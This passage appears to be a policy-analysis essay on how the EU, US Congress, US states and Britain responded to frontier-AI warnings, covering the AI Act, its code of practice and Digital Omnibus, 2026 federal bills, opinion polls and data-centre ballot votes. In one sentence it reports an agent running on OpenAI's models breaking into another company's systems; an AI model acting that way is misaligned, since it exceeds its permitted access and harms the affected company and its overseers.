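The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, essentially as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by use, so a system that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. A model that people could use for nearly anything didn't fit this scheme. Some governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT came out. The version that ministers agreed on in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out most of the duties later.

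The European Parliament was still writing its own version of the AI Act. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, a dozen of its members published a reply. They thought some of the letter's scenarios were alarmist, but they agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention and promised to use the Act to write rules for it. Such a direct link between a warning and a legal text is rare, although some of these members had been drafting similar rules before the letter appeared. In June the Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models.

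EU laws need the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. By October, negotiators from the two were close to a compromise that put extra requirements on only the largest models. On 10 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on the models themselves. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate only how the models were used.

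France's Mistral was about seven months old. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until the previous year and campaigned openly against the Parliament's text. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced about $500 million in funding, much of it from large German companies. Both companies argued for regulating products rather than models. But Italy had no comparable company, so lobbying by national favourites is probably not the whole explanation. All three governments also worried about depending on American technology.

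The Council's voting rules made it hard for the three governments to win outright. A law passes with the votes of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Blocking one takes at least four states representing more than 35 per cent of the population, and only three had objected. Blocking the models chapter would also have meant blocking the rest of the Act, which governments had been negotiating for more than two years and everyone wanted to finish before the European elections in June 2024. On 17 November 2023, a week after the three governments objected, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then reinstated him within days. Supporters of binding rules could cite this as a reason not to leave companies to govern themselves.

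On 8 December negotiators agreed on two sets of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

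When the negotiators chose the threshold, GPT-4 probably exceeded it, Google's Gemini may have, and no European model did. The heavier duties therefore fell on American companies first, which made the compromise easier for France and Germany to accept. This changed as models grew, and by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

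France complained about the deal for weeks afterwards, but the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard throughout the autumn that Europe needed to protect an independent alternative to American companies.

### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act's duties on models are fairly general. Thirteen independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does. It also gives up the legal certainty that signing provides, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes.

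Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatory companies, including Anthropic but none of the leading Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews (2025), its head of global affairs said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

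Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which deals with the most dangerous models, but not the chapters on copyright and transparency. That choice suggests the company objected more to other parts of the Act than to its rules on catastrophic risk.

### The Digital Omnibus

In early July 2025 the heads of several large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay a large part of the Act after all, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

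The official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies needed them to show compliance with the "high-risk" duties, which cover uses such as hiring and credit checks and were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cooley notes that member states as well as companies had raised concerns about the pace.

The Omnibus became law in eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. The same veto players had to approve both, but the deadline changed what would happen if they failed to agree. Failure in 2023 would have left Europe with no AI Act, whereas failure in 2026 would have left companies with duties and no standards for meeting them. Hardly anyone in the Parliament or the Council preferred that to a delay. The amended law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

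Besides weakening the Act, the Omnibus added prohibited uses and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It left the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, as the law firm Heuking (2026) points out.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
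| Models with systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems such as hiring tools | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU did not delay the duties that matter most for frontier risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these duties cover large-scale harms from loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and commission independent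 evaluations, with access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers well. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more people for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. The Act is at step 4 (a binding rule) on the uptake scale, and will reach step 5 when the Office first enforces the frontier duties against a company.

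Legislative institutions may explain why these duties survived, since only the Commission can propose an amendment to an EU law, and it chose not to propose weakening this chapter. But the pressure for a delay came largely from companies that use AI in their products and would have had to meet the high-risk duties. Most leading developers had already signed the code and changed their practices to fit it. If OpenAI, Google and Mistral had campaigned against the models chapter in 2025 as hard as Airbus and ASML campaigned for a pause, the Commission might have reopened that chapter too.

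### Congress and the state laws

The US Senate was also working on AI in the autumn of 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine private forums at which senators heard from company heads, researchers and campaigners. The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 but no general law on frontier AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame this on his decision to work in private. That is probably not the main reason, because the EU's negotiators also met in private. Unlike the senators, they had a text to amend and a deadline set by an approaching election.

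A bill in Congress can also fail without anyone voting against it, because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most bills then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The first frontier-AI measure that lawmakers seriously tried to get through this system would have used preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Because it was a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes, but Republicans had 53 senators and could lose only three.

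Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the ban would block laws protecting children and musicians. She and Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt those laws. Then the legal think tank LawAI published an analysis showing that the exemption might not work, and conservative activists called her office. She withdrew from the deal within about a day, Cruz gave up, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

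The margin exaggerates how much senators cared about catastrophic risk. Transformer argued at the time that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Campaigners against AI catastrophe won because more influential people, with quite different concerns, were on the same side.

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. The bill passed in December 2025 without the ban, although it included rules on military uses of AI, as Tech Policy Press reports. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and in March 2026 the White House went back to Congress to ask for a law that would override the states' AI laws.

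The obstacles in Congress stopped a federal frontier-AI safety law, but they also kept the White House and its industry allies from removing California's and New York's.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years in exchange for new federal oversight. The draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the federal testing body CAISI a budget of $100 million a year and required frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. This went further than the Illinois law, which checks only whether a company follows its own policy.

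The trade satisfied too few people. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Safety campaigners were divided. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier safety but judged that it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors rewrote the preemption. Supporters replied that waiting for a better Congress would delay building federal expertise, which needed to start immediately.

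In the simple example with scores from 0 to 10, the players disagree only about how strict the law should be. Here they also disagreed about who should regulate. A second issue can make a deal easier, because each side can concede on the issue it cares about less. It can also create new opponents, which seems to have been the larger effect in 2026.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the draft's provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It drew some support from both sides of the regulation debate. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward" in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. But the bill still aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

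By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, and none had reached the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one of them as requiring transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. The House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs that same week, so a lack of floor time wasn't the only problem.

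Senators had their own bills by then. Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce one requiring a "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a safety bill. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators said that none of these was advancing.

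The debate over preemption then shifted heavily in the states' favour. On 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards that left states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By early December there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

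| Measure | Main content | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, later cut to five | Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Outside audits; three-year preemption | Remained a draft; leaders of both parties in the House were cool |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, since revised | Independent verification of developers; no binding federal safety standards | No House vote by September; Trahan's revision has no formal Republican sponsor |
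| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Just introduced by a Democratic senator, Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies; liability; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praised it for leaving room for her state's own rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). So dropping preemption of state rules can win Republican votes as well as lose them. It may also be why Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

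If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The two December bills and the revised FRONTIER Act have very little time left, because every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Whether institutions explain the timing or only the form

Britain is an awkward case for this view because it has the fewest veto players of the three democracies, yet is the only one where no legislature, national or regional, has passed a frontier-AI law. Tsebelis would answer that having a single veto player makes change possible without causing it. This is fair, but the theory then mainly explains why people who wanted to legislate failed. Sunak didn't want to legislate, and Starmer never introduced the bill he had promised.

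Whether a bill was already moving through the legislature predicts the European and British results better than the number of veto players does. It also fits California's SB 53, which Scott Wiener wrote into an existing bill. This explanation may be circular, since a bill usually moves because powerful people want it to. That isn't a serious problem in the EU's case, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 for reasons unrelated to the warnings of 2023. It wanted to protect consumers and fundamental rights and to keep a single market for AI products. If the EU had started from nothing in 2024, it might well have no rules on frontier models today, since the three largest member states had just opposed them and by late 2025 the Commission was delaying other AI rules.

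But a bill's progress through Congress doesn't guarantee a vote. The FRONTIER Act had bipartisan sponsors during the summer when an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the House still did not vote on it.

American veto points are also less of an obstacle than they appear. The same Congress passed a major bill to speed up environmental permits for energy projects. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026). Trump signed it two days later. Members had been negotiating over permits for years, and many companies wanted the change. Frontier AI was a newer subject, and supporters of the AI bill were still arguing about state laws. Both bills faced the same number of veto points, so that number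 can't explain why only one passed.

Institutions explain the timing of the European response quite well. The coming elections pushed negotiators to finish in December 2023, and the Act's timetable applied the duties from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from August 2026. No accident or new warning determined any of these dates. The drawback was that more than three years passed after the Center for AI Safety's statement before anyone could fine a developer for ignoring the duties.

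In the United States, legislative institutions explain the form of the government's response better than its timing. A president who can't rely on Congress acts through executive orders and old statutes, as both Biden and Trump did, and states fill part of the gap left by Congress. But nothing about Congress explains why the Trump administration began to worry about frontier models in April 2026 rather than a year earlier.

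The next Congress will provide a clearer test of this view. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) expects them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Senator Hickenlooper wants the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for that job, has promised mandatory independent evaluations of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Democrats will still be short of 60 votes, and Trump will still have his veto. If a frontier-AI law passes anyway, something other than the institutions must have caused it, because the institutions will not have changed. If a willing majority brings a bill to the floor and the 60-vote rule or a veto stops it, that will be better evidence for this view than anything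 Congress has done so far.

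## The view that voters decide

On election day, voters changed which party will control Congress from January 2027, though its veto points will stay the same. That day they also opposed data centres in nearly every town that put them to a vote. If voters decide how elected governments respond to warnings, a federal law on frontier AI should be much closer than it was a year ago.

On this view, a member of Congress who ignores a majority on an issue that hardly anyone votes on will probably lose nothing. But if enough people would change their vote over the issue, politicians who ignore them can lose their seats, and politicians often act before an election proves it. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They found that policy tended to move in the same direction as opinion, especially when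 the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

### When majorities lose

Page later reached a much gloomier conclusion with Martin Gilens in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the federal government made each change within four years. The government made only about 43 per cent of the changes that 80 per cent of the public supported. Once Gilens and Page allowed for what affluent Americans and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect.

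Other researchers think this overstates the power of the rich. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on roughly nine in ten of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time. Large majorities also lose partly because it is hard to get any change through Congress, whoever wants it. On either reading, a poll showing 80 per cent support for AI safety testing is weak evidence that a law will pass.

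Christopher Wlezien had earlier proposed a different complication in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He argued that people who tell a pollster they want more of something are comparing what they want with what they have. In symbols, R = P* − P, where R is the demand for more, P* is the level of policy the public prefers, and P is the current level. Suppose voters want AI rules of strictness 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the law stands at 2, so their demand for more is 4. If the legislature raises the law to 5, demand falls to 1, although they still want 6. Wlezien found that Americans' demand for more defence spending fell in this way after the government spent more.

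For AI, this implies that today's large majorities for regulation partly reflect how little regulation there is. A modest law might then remove the public pressure for a stronger one. But the public can react only to policies it notices, and very few voters could say what California's SB 53 requires. So the effect is probably weak for technical laws and stronger for visible actions, such as a federal agency blocking a well-known model.

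### What people want from AI policy

In the broadest recent comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries strongly agreed that "AI requires regulation". They then chose the better proposal from pairs of invented ones, which varied on whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

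The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and too weak in China to be statistically significant. People in five of the countries, including Britain and Germany, preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The publics of the two countries that build nearly all frontier models therefore put little pressure on their governments to agree a treaty.

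These results count against the view that voters decide. British, German and American respondents want much the same thing, yet Germany has binding rules on frontier models through the EU, while Britain has none and the US has no federal ones. The German government had tried to weaken those rules. Such similar opinions can't explain the differences in policy, although they may limit what each government could do.

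The thermostat model doesn't explain the pattern either. As the model would predict, support for regulation was lower in Germany, which has the AI Act, than in Britain or the US. But it was among the highest in China, which regulates AI services closely. This isn't a fair test of Wlezien's model, because the question was whether AI needs regulation at all, and the model is about whether people want more than they have. The experiment is also limited as evidence about frontier risk, because its proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war. Respondents rated even the less popular options favourably, which suggests that they like the idea of rules more than any particular design.

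American polls on the pace of AI have been fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February in which 63 per cent of adults chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly". Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

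Support for safety rules is higher still. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll from June, voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The institute campaigns for such standards, and in its question it described them as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, goals that few people would oppose. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found high support without that description. In that poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards after being told that they might slow AI down.

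Polls on extinction vary much more, mostly because they ask different things. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, a survey for the online magazine *The Argument*, asked whether extinction was likely. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned, and according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, only about half of those who said yes were "very" concerned. Two news stories from 16 September, probably about the same survey, describe its results differently. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes respondents as afraid, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see a moderate risk.

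| Source | Sample and date | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Think AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Common Dreams | Americans, reported 16 September 2026 | See some risk that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24 to 27 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
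| Anadolu Ajansı | Same Quinnipiac poll | Very concerned | 38% |

A politician could quote either 27 or 73 per cent from this table and be telling the truth.

Elected officials have become more favourable to regulation too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of putting the same questions to 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the best-known warnings appeared during or shortly before the second, so it's impossible to tell which of them mattered. These officials can't regulate frontier developers,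 and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

### How many people vote on it

Jain's poll is the most useful one here because it asked the same people whether they believed the warnings and how important they considered the issue. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought extinction was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought that AI would probably end humanity and still ranked other things higher. This need not be irrational, since they may doubt that their vote could change the outcome, or may give a pollster an answer that they don't act on.

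By autumn, some measures of salience were much higher. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarises an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and one by Gallup. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports another question from the AP-NORC survey. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the result of NBC's exit poll.

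| What the poll measured | Date in 2026 | AI | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of your two top issues | 29 May to 3 June | 6% | | Jain |
| Among the most important issues in your vote | 8 to 12 October | 35% | Economy: 85% | EconoTimes |
| High priority for the next Congress | 8 to 12 October | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living: about 80% | Sanders and Catalini |
| Extremely important to your vote | 1 to 19 October | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran: 47% | EconoTimes |
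| Crucial or major factor in your vote | 3 November | 56% (AI and data centres) | | Stanciuc |

AI probably did become more salient over the summer, but most of the difference between 6 and 56 per cent could come from how the questions were asked. People who can name only two issues have to leave most out, while people asked about each factor separately can call them all major. The highest figure also combines AI with data centres. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a national survey of midterm voters, about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

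The timing of the main rules also counts against this view. Biden's order, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all came before that June poll, in which one voter in seventeen put AI near the top. Britain founded its institute when AI was an even more specialised subject. These governments were not acting out of fear of losing an election over frontier risk.

Supporters of the view can answer that the laws companies manage to soften are the ones made without public attention, as Pepper Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict. If so, greater public attention should produce stricter laws from now on. The three federal proposals under consideration in December 2026 fit that prediction, since all of them would let the government block a dangerous model, which no American frontier AI law does. But they are weak evidence, because a bill is easy to propose.

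### How AI becomes a party issue

Governments can act on public pressure more easily when both parties feel it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state legislators handled AI before the parties had fixed positions. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also traced four debates over AI rules that became law between 2019 and 2022.

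In the survey, 65 per cent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. They differed over how to regulate it. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans, who mostly preferred lighter oversight.

The debates followed a similar pattern. Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued over whether racial bias was a real problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one for public access to the software's documents, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, a bill about racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line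 vote in 2021. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI stays bipartisan while it looks like a new problem, and becomes partisan when someone links it to an issue the parties already fight about.

The sample is small and self-selected, and none of the four laws was about catastrophic risk. But the conclusion suggests that frontier risk starts with some political advantages, because it is new, neither party is closely identified with it, and prominent scientists say it is real. The remedies are more likely to meet opposition, since most require a larger federal agency, and support for building government capacity on AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republican legislators than among Democrats.

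It's unclear whether voters are dividing in the same way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. Yet the AI Policy Institute called partisan differences in its June poll negligible. Both could be right, because the institute mostly asked which policy people preferred, and someone can support safety standards without worrying about extinction. Liberals may worry more because they distrust the president now in charge of AI policy. If that's the main reason, the gap could shrink when a Democrat takes office.

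### Asking the public directly

Governments also invite comments on AI policy, which in principle lets them learn what people want without waiting for an election. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations. Australia received 510 submissions, the US 326 and Colombia 73, each from far less than 1 per cent of the population. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of the published Australian ones, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the governments responded to the comments, and concluded that officials weren't really listening.

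That conclusion may be too harsh, at least for the US. The 2024 American consultation was about whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. That July, the agency running it recommended against restrictions for the time being. The comments may have had nothing to do with that decision, but it isn't a clear case of officials ignoring the public. It's also doubtful that officials should follow 326 volunteers, whose views may be very different from those of the voters in the polls. The study shows that consultations are a poor way to find out what the public wants, which is a different problem from governments knowing what the public wants and ignoring it.

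### What voters rejected in November

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Stanciuc also reports that Democrats who had campaigned against the build-out won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

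The ballot measures overstate the opposition a little, because towns tend to hold these votes where opponents have already organised. But national polls also show opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found 49 per cent opposed in February and March, but 30 per cent chose its survey's neutral option, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that opposition grew.

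It's harder to say that AI changed control of Congress. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result largely to voters' exasperation with the president. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, sees no single Democratic mandate on AI. The record of the AI super PACs doesn't settle whether AI changed the outcome either.

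The complaints about data centres were mostly local and practical, and none of those cited here is about a model escaping human control. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. In Texas, where a tax exemption for data centres may cost the state a projected $3.3 billion, an organiser quoted by Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, said that rural voters connected the tax breaks with school closures. Separately, 41 per cent of employed Americans in the Annenberg survey feared losing work or hours to AI.

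Texas is still a good example of a politician responding to a salient issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had presided over one of the fastest data-centre build-outs in the country. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. He lost anyway to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium.

### Whether the anger helps frontier safety

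Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If he is right, anger about data centres will also advance safety measures. Politicians who have won by opposing AI companies have less reason to fear them on other subjects. Senator Chris Van Hollen was already calling for mandatory safeguards and testing in September, according to Common Dreams. The new majorities also don't need Trump's signature to hold hearings and demand documents from companies, so Congress may learn more about frontier models even if it passes no law.

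Stopping construction could also slow frontier AI directly, though companies might build elsewhere. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. A 6,400-megawatt complex already under construction in Texas is meant mostly for Anthropic, the leading developer most in favour of safety rules. A moratorium like this wouldn't count as uptake, because no frontier-risk warning would have caused it, but it could affect the risk more than many measures that do count.

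The opposite reading is that concern about data centres draws attention away from frontier risk. A legislator who wants to show voters that she has stood up to AI companies can make them pay for their own electricity, which is easier to explain than an audit of a model's safety tests. Companies can also settle these complaints with money, which may end the anger without changing the models. This has arguably happened once already, when the House passed its bill on data centres' energy costs in September and left the AI bills pending.

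If Jacobson and colleagues are right, data centres could also make AI more partisan by attaching it to old arguments about energy, taxes and corporate power. So far the opposition crosses party lines, since 76 per cent of voters must include many Republicans. That may change if Democrats keep winning elections on the issue.

The displacement reading has somewhat better evidence so far, but the new Congress hasn't met yet. Voters' anger probably helps more to block measures than to create new rules. A senator who votes to override state AI laws now has to explain to angry voters why he sided with the industry, and the AI Policy Institute found that overriding those laws was the least popular proposal it tested. Such a measure had already lost by 99 to 1 in 2025. Writing a good testing regime takes legislators who care about the details, and few of November's voters asked for one.

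State legislatures will provide early evidence. Texas has until the middle of 2027 to pass the laws on water, electricity, air and property rights that would end Hinojosa's proposed moratorium. If Texas, Ohio and Georgia restrict data centres but do nothing about frontier models, that will support the displacement reading. It would count against that reading if legislators who won after campaigning on data centres sponsored frontier-safety bills more often than party colleagues who didn't campaign on the issue.

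## The view that events and foreign rivalry outweigh domestic politics

The explanations so far all attribute a government's response to causes inside its own country. But in the first half of 2025, governments with little in common politically began to talk much less about AI risk. Britain had a fairly new Labour government, the United States a new Republican one, and France a centrist president in his eighth year. If they all changed in the same way at once, the cause probably lay outside all of them. Leaders, agencies and lobbyists would then explain only how each government carried out a change that would have happened anyway.

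### The turn of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one and reportedly cost far less to build. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the American chipmaker Nvidia's shares suffered record losses a week later, and that an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

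The Paris summit opened three weeks after the release. France, which hosted it with India, had called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that Britain had used in 2023. JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the closing declaration, though China and dozens of other countries signed it. On 14 February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department took "safety" out of its own institute's name. Kraus notes that the word "safety" never appears in the G7 leaders' statement on AI and prosperity, issued that month. In 2023 the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models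 that could copy themselves.

Kraus also notes that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act, and NATO published a plan to "win the technology adoption race". This many examples are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Much of this evidence, though, consists of government statements. Over the same year, the EU's duties on frontier developers began to apply, and California and New York both enacted frontier-AI laws. The British institute continued testing models under its new name. The one clear step down the uptake scale was Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which he had promised in 2023. In August 2025, Kraus called safety measures "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". That was a fair description of summits and communiqués, but binding rules on frontier models became more common.

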